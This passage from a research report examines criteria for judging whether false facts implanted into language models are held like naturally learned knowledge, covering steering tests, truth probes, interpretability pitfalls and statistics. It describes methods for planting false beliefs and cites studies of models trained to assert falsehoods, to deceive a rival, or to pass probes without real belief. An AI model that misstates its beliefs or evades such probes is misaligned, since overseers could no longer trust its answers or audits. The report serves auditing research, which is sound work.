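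The opposite mistake is also possible, because facts that respond differently to steering can have the same flip point. If the margin falls linearly, the flip point is the starting margin divided by the rate of fall. An implanted fact that starts with a margin of 2 and falls by 0.5 per unit of α flips at α = 4, like the natural fact, but it responds half as strongly.

Probabilities can mislead in the same way. If TRUE and FALSE are the only options, a margin of 2 gives TRUE a probability of 0.88 and a margin of 4 gives it 0.98. A push that lowers both margins by 1 reduces the first probability by 0.15 and the second by 0.03. Marks and Tegmark's measure uses probabilities, which works for averages over similar statements but less well for comparing two facts when the model is more confident in one than the other.

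*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarizes a curve by the slope of the best-fitting line through the average margins at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. It also reports how many inputs move the wrong way, which the average can hide. For example, if the margin falls by 1.5 per unit of strength for eight statements about an implanted fact and rises by 1 for two others, the average fall is 1. A natural fact whose margin falls by 1 for every statement has the same average but responds consistently.

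Even slopes must be compared carefully, because real steering responses are curved. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a theoretical result by Taimeskhanov and colleagues in which the response to steering follows a tanh curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The prompt determines where on the curve the response starts. If margins followed 5 tanh(*x*/5), a fact with a margin of 2 would have a slope of 0.84 and a fact with a margin of 4 would have a slope of 0.36, even though both were on the same curve.

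In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, steering along truth directions had a larger effect when the model was more confident at the start. Either pattern could make implanted and natural facts respond differently only because the model's confidence in them differs. The simplest remedy is to choose natural facts with the same starting margin as the implanted one and compare their full response curves over small steering strengths. As with circuits, the spread among natural facts is the baseline, and implanted true facts are a control.

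*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also found that directions specific to one domain mostly improved the model's truthfulness, while a direction shared across domains reduced it. A researcher who steers the cake claim should therefore try both a general direction and one fitted on natural baking facts. If the implanted claim responded to the general direction but not to the baking one, a test using only the general direction would miss the difference.

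### Where implanted facts might differ

The models in *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) would suit this test well, though the paper used probes rather than steering. It finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent events, using two kinds of dataset. One came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a description of a world in which the outcome had happened, including its consequences. Both datasets made the finetuned model assert the false outcome.

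They then measured the margin by which a truth probe still scored the true outcome above the false one, in units of the spread of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. After training on the coherent story, most models had a negative margin, meaning the probe scored the false outcome higher. Training on the instructed answers left more of the original belief in place. Steering could show whether the two kinds of model differ only in their starting margins, which would give parallel curves, or also in how strongly the verdict depends on the truth direction.

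They also found that when they trained the model on wrong answers to mathematics and trivia questions, it gave wrong answers in its own words but still assigned higher probabilities to the right ones in multiple-choice questions. For an implanted fact of this kind, the TRUE/FALSE margin before steering could favour the opposite answer from the one the model gives freely. Researchers should therefore also check whether steering changes the model's open answers.

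There is also a theoretical reason to expect implanted and natural facts to respond differently in some cases. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), a one-layer toy model memorized individual facts within a few training steps but learned to separate true from false along a linear direction only much later. If finetuning works similarly, a model could recall a new fact before connecting it to the truth direction, and the fact's response curve would be unusually flat. But a large pretrained model already has a truth direction, so it might make that connection much more quickly.

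*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that adding the difference between a trained and an untrained model to the untrained one can also shift its stated beliefs. This experiment doesn't compare implanted facts with natural ones.

### Pushing the answer instead of the truth

Equal curves could just mean that *v* makes the model more likely to say FALSE about anything. In that case, every margin would fall at the same rate, regardless of how the model stored the facts.

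*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can easily confuse the truth with the answer a model is required to give. Models had to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases cannot distinguish them. In a Gemma model trained to deceive the rival, such a probe ranked the rival cases almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of case ranked them perfectly, so the true bit was still readable.

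In the TRUE/FALSE test, too, a statement's truth and the correct answer always go together. Jayabahu separated meaning from output by having the model answer with letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial, and the same method would help here. If K means "true" in one prompt and "false" in the next, a push that only favours the letter K will raise the margin in one and lower it in the other. A general bias towards rejecting statements could persist despite the change of letters, so it would still be worth asking the model to set an oven after the push.

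Finetuning can rotate the truth direction, so it also matters which model is used to fit *v*. After Open Character Training, the cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.4. At that cosine, a push of length 1 along the old direction moves the activation only 0.4 along the new one. Steering with the old direction wouldn't bias a comparison between two facts in the same model, because both receive the same push, but it could make the finetuned model seem less responsive than the original.

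### Pushes that are too large

At high strengths, implanted and natural facts will respond alike for a reason that has nothing to do with how the model stores them. Language models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer's main computations. Ignoring some details, the next component receives

(*h* + α*v*) / ‖*h* + α*v*‖,

which approaches *v*/‖*v*‖ as α grows. The original activation *h* disappears from the result, and with it any difference between the facts. This is roughly why, as *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* explains, different prompts converge on the same response at large strengths.

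Strong steering also makes the model's predictions worse in general. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a quadratic approximation of how prediction loss changes with α, which could help researchers set a limit without trying every strength. They would have to set the limit separately for each model, because activations differ in size between models. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), the tested strengths went up to 5,000 for a Gemma model and 500 for a Qwen model.

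That study also compared each steering vector with ten random vectors at the same strength, and flagged a result as degraded if the model's choices fell to about 50–50 and its logits approached those under random steering. The same control would be useful for implanted facts. If random vectors lower the margin for 450°F faster than the margins for matched natural facts, the implanted fact is more fragile in general, and its response to the truth direction is weaker evidence about truth.

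### Pushes through unused pathways

Even moderate steering can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers replace an activation's component along one direction with the corresponding component from another prompt.

Suppose that two numbers inside a feed-forward block are (1, 0) for statement A and (−1, 0) for statement B. The first number differs between the statements but does not affect later computations. The second would change the answer if it were nonzero, but it is always 0 on ordinary text. A search for a direction that changes the answer might return the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. Moving B along this diagonal until its projection matches A's adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The second number is now nonzero, so the answer changes,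 although the model never used either number to tell the statements apart.

Mass-mean directions avoid this particular problem because the difference between the two statements is (2, 0), whose second number is zero. Makelov and colleagues also argue that interventions on the activations passed between layers, where Marks and Tegmark steered, are less prone to the problem than interventions inside feed-forward blocks.

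Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that the next layer ignores and checking whether the rest still has most of the effect. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a small network that copies its input through one hidden unit. Changing that unit from 1 to 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. When the ignored part is removed, the output reaches only 1.8, so the unit fails the test even though the network uses it. Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. In one task, the directions found in GPT-2's feed-forward layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time.

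Their example shows that the test can reject a genuine direction, but not that every effective push uses the model's normal route. Makelov and colleagues also show that replacing an activation along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit of the kind made by ROME, a knowledge-editing method. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway whether or not the edited layer stored the fact. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that editing succeeded at layers where tracing had little effect. The model might then recall an edited fact through this unusual route every time, in which case an unusual response to steering would reflect a real difference from natural facts.

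Steering can activate unused pathways even without a search for a special direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions, including ones based on mean differences, move activations outside their natural range. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also trigger computations that never occur on ordinary text.

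Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They added hidden units to four models. Many of these units stayed at zero on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed activations past the normal range. By switching the units off, they could tell exactly which successful interventions had depended on them. Measuring the distance between the altered activation and the nearest natural one did not help identify these interventions. On a pronoun task, interventions that worked through the hidden units were usually closer to natural activations than the others.

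One method reruns the intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. It worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task depended on them, but only for directions found by a search that had to avoid the genuine direction.

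Researchers could apply the same check to the response curves. If keeping later neurons in range flattened the curve for 450°F much more than the curves for matched natural facts, steering would be changing the model's judgment of the implanted fact through a different mechanism, even if the original curves had been identical.

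## Which criteria are necessary, and which can be met without real equivalence?

Most of the criteria are necessary only in a weak form. An implanted fact should do about as well on them as matched natural facts, which rarely meet them perfectly. Almost none is sufficient, because a fact can often pass even if the model represents it quite differently from natural facts. Complete inseparability is the hardest standard to meet without real equivalence, but natural facts would probably fail it too.

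### Two questions for each criterion

If an implanted fact fails a necessary criterion, that is evidence that the model represents it differently from naturally learned knowledge. Passing a criterion is only weak evidence of equivalence when the criterion is easy to meet in other ways. The table shows whether each criterion is necessary and whether it can be met without real equivalence.

| Criterion | Must a fact held like natural knowledge pass? | Can a fact not held that way pass? |
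|---|---|---|
| An ordinary truth probe classifies it as true | Yes, about as often as matched facts | Easily, with a persuasive prompt |
| No probe separates it from natural facts | No | Yes, mostly when the search is weak |
| The model recalls it through the same layers and components | Roughly | Yes, after an edit to those layers |
| It activates the same dictionary features | Roughly | Yes, if only a few features differ |
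| The model doesn't register it as false | Yes, with a few exceptions | Yes, if the model is pretending |
| Overall activations are similar | Roughly | Easily |
| It doesn't surface on unrelated text | Yes | Easily, since an unedited model passes |
| It responds to steering like matched facts | Yes, at equal confidence | Yes, if the push is too strong |

The truth probe is the strongest candidate for a necessary criterion. If the model represents the implanted 450°F claim the way it represents ordinary truths, a probe that separates ordinary truths from falsehoods should classify the claim as true. An implanted fact can still fail for an irrelevant reason, such as unfamiliar wording, so a researcher should first check that naturally learned facts pass when worded the same way. Passing is weak evidence of equivalence, because facts supplied in the prompt usually pass too.

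The absence of falsity words is a similar requirement, and a few naturally learned truths may fail it. Text about vaccine safety is full of rebuttals, so a model might have words like "false" in its activations while it processes a true claim that it accepts. An implanted fact can meet the requirement even if the model doesn't believe it, because the model may be treating it as part of a game or may have stopped assessing such claims.

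An implanted fact needs to share layers and features with natural facts only roughly, because natural facts also differ from one another. Their strongest tracing effects occur at widely different layers, and any two facts differ in the features for their own content. An implanted fact can also meet either criterion without being equivalent to a natural one. AlphaEdit writes facts into layers that natural recall uses, yet most of its facts stay shallow. Two statements can share nearly all their features while only one activates a feature for false claims.

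An unedited model passes two of the tests perfectly, because it has a CKA of 1 with itself and no shift on unrelated text, yet it still represents 350°F as the right temperature. These two tests are therefore informative only if other evidence shows that training implanted the fact. The steering test can also be passed without real equivalence, because steering that is strong enough, or that favours the answer FALSE to every question, makes any two facts look alike.

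### Complete inseparability is too strict

No two facts could meet this standard if it were taken literally, since a plane can separate any two distinct activations. Researchers therefore ask whether a probe trained to separate two groups of facts also works on facts left out of its training. Two groups of natural facts would probably fail this version too, because even if they match in topic, they can differ in when and how often they appeared in the model's training data.

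Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that probes can tell facts learned early in finetuning from facts learned late. They ran the finetuning several times with different invented names, and the direction that ordered the facts by time was roughly the same in each run. They suspect that this direction already existed in the pretrained model, because directions created separately in each run would not be expected to line up. If they are right, the model may also encode roughly when it learned natural facts, though they didn't test this. But the direction between the two most recent groups of facts also put the four earlier groups in the right order, so they suggest that the method might extend back into pretraining.

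Familiarity seems to matter as well as time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that another direction, which separated names the model had never seen from names it had, also arranged the groups in the order the model was trained on them. An obscure natural fact could lie closer to the "never seen" end than a famous one, so a probe might separate the two even though the model learned both in pretraining.

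The criterion needs a baseline to be usable. Suppose a probe separates natural facts that appeared late in pretraining from earlier ones with 70% accuracy. If a similar probe separates implanted facts from natural ones with 72% accuracy, implanted facts are hardly more distinctive than late-learned natural facts. An accuracy of 95% would indicate a real difference. Researchers could make this comparison using models with published training data.

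### A fixed pass mark is wrong too

A researcher might instead require that a truth probe classify the implanted fact as true in, say, 90% of wordings, but some naturally learned facts would fail that test. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that Qwen3 14B's answers and representations were both unreliable for the study's subtler questions, even with no prior conversation. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, correctly answered 99% of general factual questions, but only 86% of questions about its own consciousness and 78% of questions about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions.

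A fixed threshold can also be too easy to meet. In the LessWrong experiments, the false claim about a new dwarf planet scored 0.85 or more before any training.

The defensible demand is that implanted facts fall within the spread of matched natural ones. Suppose *n* natural facts match the implanted one, and *k* of them score as low as it does or lower. If the implanted fact were just another member of the group, the chance of it ranking this low would be

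*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

With 20 natural facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Even if all 20 untouched facts in Slocum and colleagues' design were good matches, they would barely be enough to call a single implanted fact unusual at the 5% threshold.

Testing a group of implanted facts works better. If they match natural facts, about one in ten should fall outside the range that contains the middle 90% of natural facts. The probability that 8 or more out of 20 would do so by chance is about 1 in 2,400, assuming that the facts are independent and the range is exact.

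Requiring a pass on every test would also be wrong. If each of the eight tests in the table independently rejected 5% of natural facts, about 34% of natural facts (1 − 0.95⁸) would fail at least one.

The weakness of this approach is that almost anything falls within a wide enough spread, so researchers should report how wide the spread is and how large a difference they could have detected. Unusually high scores matter too. ROME edits, for example, are easy to detect, apparently because the model is more confident in them than in ordinary facts.

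### Hard cases

A prompted fact can easily pass a truth probe. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on Gemma's activations to separate right from wrong answers to yes/no questions. They measured the margin, which is the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over all the questions. They then gave the model a short conversation that declared it "opposite day" and included two reversed answers. On new science questions the margin became negative, so overall the probe scored wrong answers as truer than right ones.

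This probe might have measured which answer the situation called for, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it on training data that included opposite-day examples, labelled according to what is actually true. They then replayed conversations in which the assistant discussed its own consciousness or came to describe itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. In a staged argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations flipped each time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was playing a role and that its knowledge had not changed.

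Pretence gives mixed results. Gemma's representations hardly changed after a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, which fits Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that character prompts barely move a truth probe. But opposite day, which is also an open pretence, reversed the first probe. Whether a truth probe can detect that a model is pretending may therefore depend on the form of the pretence and on the probe's training data. Model size may matter too, since the changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and small in a 4-billion-parameter one.

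The simplest way to rule out prompted or pretended facts is to remove the prompt, since they disappear in an empty context and natural knowledge doesn't. By this standard, a fact supplied through prompt-conditioned SDF isn't held like natural knowledge either, although the model may treat it as true while it is in the prompt.

An edited model is harder to judge because an edit can succeed for one sentence but fail for its consequences. Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit many different rewrites of each claim, but its performance didn't consistently improve, so the problem probably wasn't too few edits. Such a model could still meet a criterion applied only to the edited sentence. Researchers should also test statements that follow from that sentence, such as how quickly a cake browns.

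A truth probe should classify an implanted true fact as true, but a probe might still separate it from natural facts by its recency. Implanted truths work as a control only if they are new to the model, because a fact it already knew could pass on natural learning alone. True events from after the knowledge cutoff are a good choice.

The last case is a misconception learned naturally, such as the belief that lightning never strikes the same place twice. If the model accepts it, it counts here as ordinary knowledge even though it is false, so a criterion that rejects it is too strict. If the model knows that it is a myth, a good truth probe should classify it as false, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why a probe might not. Researchers train probes on well-settled claims, for which truth and wide acceptance nearly always coincide.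 A probe could therefore learn to detect wide acceptance and give a high score to a popular myth that the model rejects.

Misconceptions that the model really accepts would be the best available control for an adversarial probe, because they are false but naturally learned. If the probe flagged implanted falsehoods but not these misconceptions, it would probably be detecting something about implanting. If it flagged both, it might be detecting some trace of the truth, or a style of claim that both share. Nobody appears to have run this comparison.

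### Training on disclaimers and on pretence

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model comes to believe a claim when the training text labels the claim false. They began every synthetic document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version summarized the false story and identified the untrue parts, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, although the models easily recognized the documents as false when asked. Notices in training conversations had the same limited effect.

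Telling the model to pretend worked much better. When Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations with that instruction in the system prompt and then removed the prompt, no implanted belief remained in any category of fact. With a similar instruction at the top of documents, the model didn't come to believe egregious facts, but some belief in the others remained. That belief was much weaker when the model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds.

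Slocum and colleagues attribute this to role-playing, but another possible reason is that the system prompt also contained the false story. The model could then produce the right replies from the prompt, with little need to store the claims in its weights. Sutradhar and Roger found a similar effect without any instruction to pretend. They trained Qwen3-8B at three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights, with each fact in the prompt. At the lowest rate, the model believed the facts only when they were in the prompt, but at the two higher rates it came to believe them without the prompt too.

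This can't easily explain everything, because the longer disclaimer also summarized the false story but did not prevent belief in plausible facts. A direct test would be to keep the story in the system prompt but leave out the instruction to pretend.

These models could also be used to test the criteria. One has absorbed a claim despite the disclaimers, and another was trained to assert the same claim without absorbing it. Slocum and colleagues compared their behavior. An internal criterion that gives the same result for both models in an empty context cannot be a good test of belief.

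### Optimising against a measure

A measure becomes less trustworthy once researchers train a model to score well on it. In Sutradhar and Roger's RL stage, the model wrote eight responses to each question. A judge model read both the reasoning and the answer, and gave a point to each response that acted on the fact without citing the prompt. Training then made the higher-scoring responses more likely.

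This reward is almost the same as Sutradhar and Roger's main measure of belief, the share of responses that would earn the point. They warn that the model may have learned to leave out the source without believing the fact any more than before. Their results on this are mixed, since the trained model held on to facts more often when a user pushed back but did slightly worse on questions that presupposed the truth. They took their main measurements on kinds of question not used in training, but this helps only partly, because a habit of not naming the source would raise those scores too. The count of falsity words is a better check because it played no part in the reward.

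Choosing the best of many attempts has a milder version of the same effect. Slocum and colleagues picked the best of 20 system prompts by its score on one belief test. If all 20 were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the best would still score about 1.9 standard deviations above average on that test. The other tests give a less biased measure of the prompt because they weren't used to choose it. Slocum and colleagues also developed their SDF recipe on Llama 3 70B, and it worked better on that model than on the other open-weight models. They can't tell whether beliefs are easier to implant in this model or whether they had tuned the recipe to it.

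Training a model against an internal probe would also weaken that probe as evidence, because the model could pass the probe without representing the fact the way it represents naturally learned knowledge.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein, who are philosophers, propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about facts that the model should know.
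- Coherence: it is logically consistent, it doesn't change with rewording, and it also covers combinations of claims.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined a probe with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even with some negated sentences in the training data. Coherence alone is also insufficient, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as a representation of truth.

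These standards apply to a model's representation of truth as a whole, whereas the criteria in this report compare one fact with others. A truth direction's score for 450°F means little unless the direction does reasonably well on all four standards. The accuracy standard can't apply to an implanted falsehood itself, because a model that fully believed it would be wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend establishing a method on true beliefs before using it to look for false ones, and a frozen truth probe works this way.

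Uniformity corresponds to training that probe on other topics, and use corresponds to steering. Coherence has no close counterpart among the eight tests, and a test for it would be worth adding. It would cover combined claims as well as the negations discussed earlier. If the model represents the cake claim as true, a truth probe should classify "cakes bake at 450°F and yeast makes dough rise" as true, and the same sentence with salt in place of yeast as false. Natural facts won't always pass these checks either, so implanted facts should again be compared with the matched spread.

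None of the four standards resembles inseparability, shared layers or a lack of salience. A belief can carry a trace of its origin and still be a belief. An implanted fact could therefore do well on all four standards and still be unsuitable for a benchmark of auditing tools, where such a trace is a problem.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time, but they think it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation. Gemma would meet this requirement for general science but fail it for the topics of the replayed conversations.

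### Do models have beliefs to compare?

Some sceptics hold that language models have no definite beliefs, only belief-like tendencies that vary with the situation. Good evidence supports this view. Slocum and colleagues' gravity model, like Wang and colleagues' earlier model, used the inverse cube law in some contexts and rejected it in others. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar instability in the activations. If a model has no settled view, the question of whether it really believes the implanted law may have no answer.

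The comparison with natural facts doesn't depend on the model having settled views, though. Suppose a model gives up the 450°F claim in 40% of role-played conversations. If it gives up matched natural facts in 38% of them, the two are alike in this respect. If it gives up the natural facts in only 5%, they clearly differ. Researchers do have to sample the range of situations they care about, rather than test a single context.

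Some sceptics go further and deny that models could have beliefs at all, because models only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, and accept that if no representation meets their standards, talk of beliefs would probably not be very useful. They point out that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

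When Sutradhar and Roger write that a model believes a fact, they mean only that it behaves as if it does. They don't claim belief for facts about the model's own situation, because the model may just be acting in line with the information in its prompt.

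## Do the criteria agree with one another and with behaviour?

The criteria agree on the clearest cases but not on some of the most important ones. Facts implanted by direct weight edits do badly on almost every test, as do the most implausible facts. Prompted facts and subtle falsehoods pass some tests and fail others. No published study seems to have scored several internal criteria on the same implanted facts, so it is unknown how well the criteria agree on individual facts. The agreement seen so far could come largely from plausibility, because plausible facts are easier to implant and may score higher on every test for that reason alone.

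### Does the model use the fact?

Slocum and colleagues test two aspects of behaviour, generality (whether the model uses a fact where it is only indirectly relevant) and robustness (whether it keeps the fact under pressure).

Three tests measure generality. In downstream tasks, the model does a practical job that depends on the implanted fact, such as writing code for a smart oven. In causal implication tests, it answers questions about a consequence of the fact, without the fact itself being mentioned. In Fermi estimates, it roughly calculates a quantity that would be different if the fact were true. Claude 4 Sonnet judges whether each answer fits the true world or the false one.

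Models given the fact by prompting or SDF usually used it in all three tests, although both did worse on downstream tasks when the fact was egregious. AlphaEdit models mostly failed. SDF also affected some distantly related beliefs. For example, a false belief about gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. As with the truth probe, high scores for after-cutoff events are weaker evidence.

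The published answers about one subtle fact show what these tests detect. In the implanted story, a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the SDF and prompted models both cited Marconi and built her discovery into their plans. The AlphaEdit model also calculated Fibonacci price levels, but only as a charting technique that real traders already use.

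The Fermi question called for an estimate of the tuition revenue from certain graduate programs in psychology and finance. The SDF model estimated $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci story, so a judge could well decide that its answer fits the false world. But its estimate nearly matched that of the AlphaEdit model, which ignored the story. These are single answers, but they show that a model can mention a fact without the fact changing its conclusion.

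Scoring rules can also make two tests disagree. On downstream tasks, the judge labels doubtful answers ambiguous, and Slocum and colleagues discard them. On causal implications, the judge generally counts an answer that doesn't mention the false story as fitting the true world. A vague answer about ovens would therefore lower the causal implications score but not affect the downstream task score.

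### Does the model keep the fact under pressure?

The robustness tests start from open-ended questions about the implanted fact. One adds the scrutiny instruction from the Kansas example. In another, the model has to find the errors in a passage that agrees with the fact. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argues against the fact for four turns.

SDF facts mostly survived, apart from some egregious ones, and the models often produced counterarguments using details from the implanted story. Prompted facts often did not survive, and AlphaEdit models also did poorly. Longer reasoning made little difference to SDF facts. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens about six implanted facts, and its position changed partway through at most about 10% of the time. They point out that models may not have learned to use reasoning to question their own beliefs.

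Contrary evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true world, SDF models became much less likely to assert the implanted fact. For most kinds of fact, the unedited model gave up its natural beliefs about as often when the search returned the *false* account, so the SDF models' result alone doesn't show that their beliefs were shallow. This is one of the few behavioral tests that compare implanted facts with natural ones.

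Behavioural tests don't always agree with one another either. Slocum and colleagues varied how many different prompts they used to generate 40,000 documents. More variety greatly improved generality but hardly affected answers to direct questions. SDF models did fairly well on direct questions about egregious facts, but much worse when they had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds. An internal criterion could therefore agree with one kind of behaviour but not another.

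### The results side by side

The table summarizes Slocum and colleagues' results. "Pass" means that the facts mostly behaved or looked like true ones.

| Implanted facts | Generality | Robustness | Standard truth probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Pass, less so if egregious | Often fail | Pass, unless egregious | Fail |
| AlphaEdit | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| SDF, after cutoff | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
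| SDF, before cutoff | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 of 5 pass |
| SDF, subtle | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| SDF, egregious | Mixed | Mixed | Often fail | Fail |

For prompted facts, the standard probe's results match those of the generality tests, and the adversarial probe's results match those of the robustness tests. So the results don't divide neatly between internal and behavioural tests. A model can use a prompted fact competently and represent it as true in context, yet abandon it when told to doubt it.

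Subtle facts implanted by SDF are the most puzzling case. The models used and defended these facts, and the standard probe classified them as true. The adversarial probe still detected them, but that isn't necessarily a sign of doubt.

The agreement about AlphaEdit is weak evidence that the tests measure the same thing, because an edit that doesn't implant the knowledge should fail every test, whatever each one measures. Agreement on how the three methods rank is also weak evidence, because there are only six possible rankings and two unrelated tests would produce the same one one time in six.

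### The tests used different models

The table combines results from different models. Slocum and colleagues ran the behavioral tests and the standard probe on copies of Llama 3.3 70B with one implanted fact each. They ran the adversarial probe on a single Llama 3.1 8B model with 40 implanted facts, and the activation comparison on Qwen3-1.7B.

The two probes may therefore not disagree about subtle facts. These facts may be less firmly implanted in the 8B model than in the 70B model, or the lack of web pages in the 8B model's training may have left stronger traces. Running the standard probe on the 8B model would be an easy first check.

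The comparison between the standard probe and behavior is better because it uses the same model and the same 24 facts. But Slocum and colleagues compare results by method and category. Agreement across categories doesn't show that, among the five subtle facts, the model best defends those with the highest probe scores.

Internal measures and behaviour agreed only partly in other studies too. In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing experiments, the training method that raised probe scores most also made models reason from false claims most often, but it did not make them stand by those claims most often. Nutter and colleagues found reality drift with both a probe and direct questions, but the two gave different results on whether the drift mainly affected real things or invented ones.

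### Plausibility as a common cause

Two tests can agree because both depend on a third factor. The obvious candidate is prior plausibility, measured by log-probability, which has an r² of about 0.6 with most of Slocum and colleagues' belief measures. They fitted an S-shaped curve, but if the relationship were linear, each of those measures would have a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.775, with plausibility.

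Suppose that an internal test *T* and a behavioral test *B* both depend this strongly on plausibility *P*, and have nothing else in common:

*T* = 0.775*P* + *e*₁ and *B* = 0.775*P* + *e*₂.

All three scores have a variance of 1, and the errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ are unrelated to plausibility (*P*) and to each other. The correlation between the internal test score (*T*) and the behavior score (*B*) is then 0.775 × 0.775, or about 0.6. This would not be good evidence that the internal test measures what drives behavior, because among equally plausible facts, a high score on one test would not help predict the score on the other.

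The partial correlation estimates how closely the tests agree once plausibility is held fixed:

(*r*_TB − *r*_TP × *r*_BP) / √((1 − *r*_TP²)(1 − *r*_BP²)).

With the numbers above, it is (0.6 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0. If the two tests had a correlation of 0.8 instead, it would be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and plausibility could not explain all of the agreement.

This correction is only as good as the measure of plausibility. Suppose log-probability has a correlation of 0.9 with real plausibility, and the two tests are related only through real plausibility. Each test's correlation with real plausibility would then be 0.775/0.9, or 0.86, and the tests' correlation with each other would be 0.74. Correcting for log-probability would still leave a partial correlation of (0.74 − 0.6)/0.4, or about 0.35.

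A partial correlation of zero can also be misleading. Plausible facts may score well because the model believes them more deeply. If plausibility were the only reason the model believed some facts more deeply than others, controlling for plausibility would remove all the real differences in belief, and two good tests would appear unrelated. The facts therefore also need to differ in how thoroughly they were implanted, for reasons unrelated to plausibility.

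### What small samples can show

The adversarial probe missed three of the five SDF facts from before the cutoff. If these were a random sample of such facts, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 15% to 95%. Even five misses out of five would give an interval of 48% to 100%. So the results can't show whether the probe misses after-cutoff facts more often than before-cutoff ones.

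Correlations are nearly as uncertain. For 24 facts, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.81, which ranges from a weak relationship to one that plausibility alone could not easily explain. A partial correlation of 0.5 over the same facts has an interval of about 0.11 to 0.76.

A study would need about 30 facts for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% threshold, and about 86 for a partial correlation of 0.3. Asking more questions about each fact makes that fact's score more precise but doesn't add to the number of facts.

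### Low falsity readings and weaker beliefs

Sutradhar and Roger come closest to testing agreement fact by fact. Their prompt-conditioned model, which accepts whatever fact appears in a marked slot, had about as few falsity words in its activations as an ordinary SDF model has for its own implanted fact. If the number of falsity words measured depth of belief, the two kinds of model should behave alike.

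The prompt-conditioned model did nearly as well as ordinary SDF on causal implications and Fermi estimates for egregious, subtle and before-cutoff facts. In one example, the slot contained the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a question asked how far above sea level Canada's capital is. On downstream tasks, the model cited the prompt far more often. After-cutoff facts are the easiest to implant with ordinary SDF but among the hardest for this method, which fell short of ordinary SDF on every test of them. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to the model having no earlier knowledge of the events, so that it credits the prompt.

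The two kinds of model had similar falsity readings, but they differed more clearly when their implanted beliefs were challenged. Some questions assumed the real facts, such as one about Tom Hanks's upcoming films when the model had been taught that he had retired to run a pottery business. Models trained with ordinary SDF did better on these questions in every category, and they also kept the implanted facts more often after direct push-back.

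Across 80 facts, the correlations between falsity readings and resistance to push-back are also mixed. Before reinforcement learning, the correlation was +0.03 (95% interval −0.20 to +0.26), so any relationship was probably weak. Afterwards, it was −0.37 (95% interval −0.53 to −0.16). A randomly chosen fact that this later model never held has a 79% chance of having a higher falsity reading than one it sometimes held.

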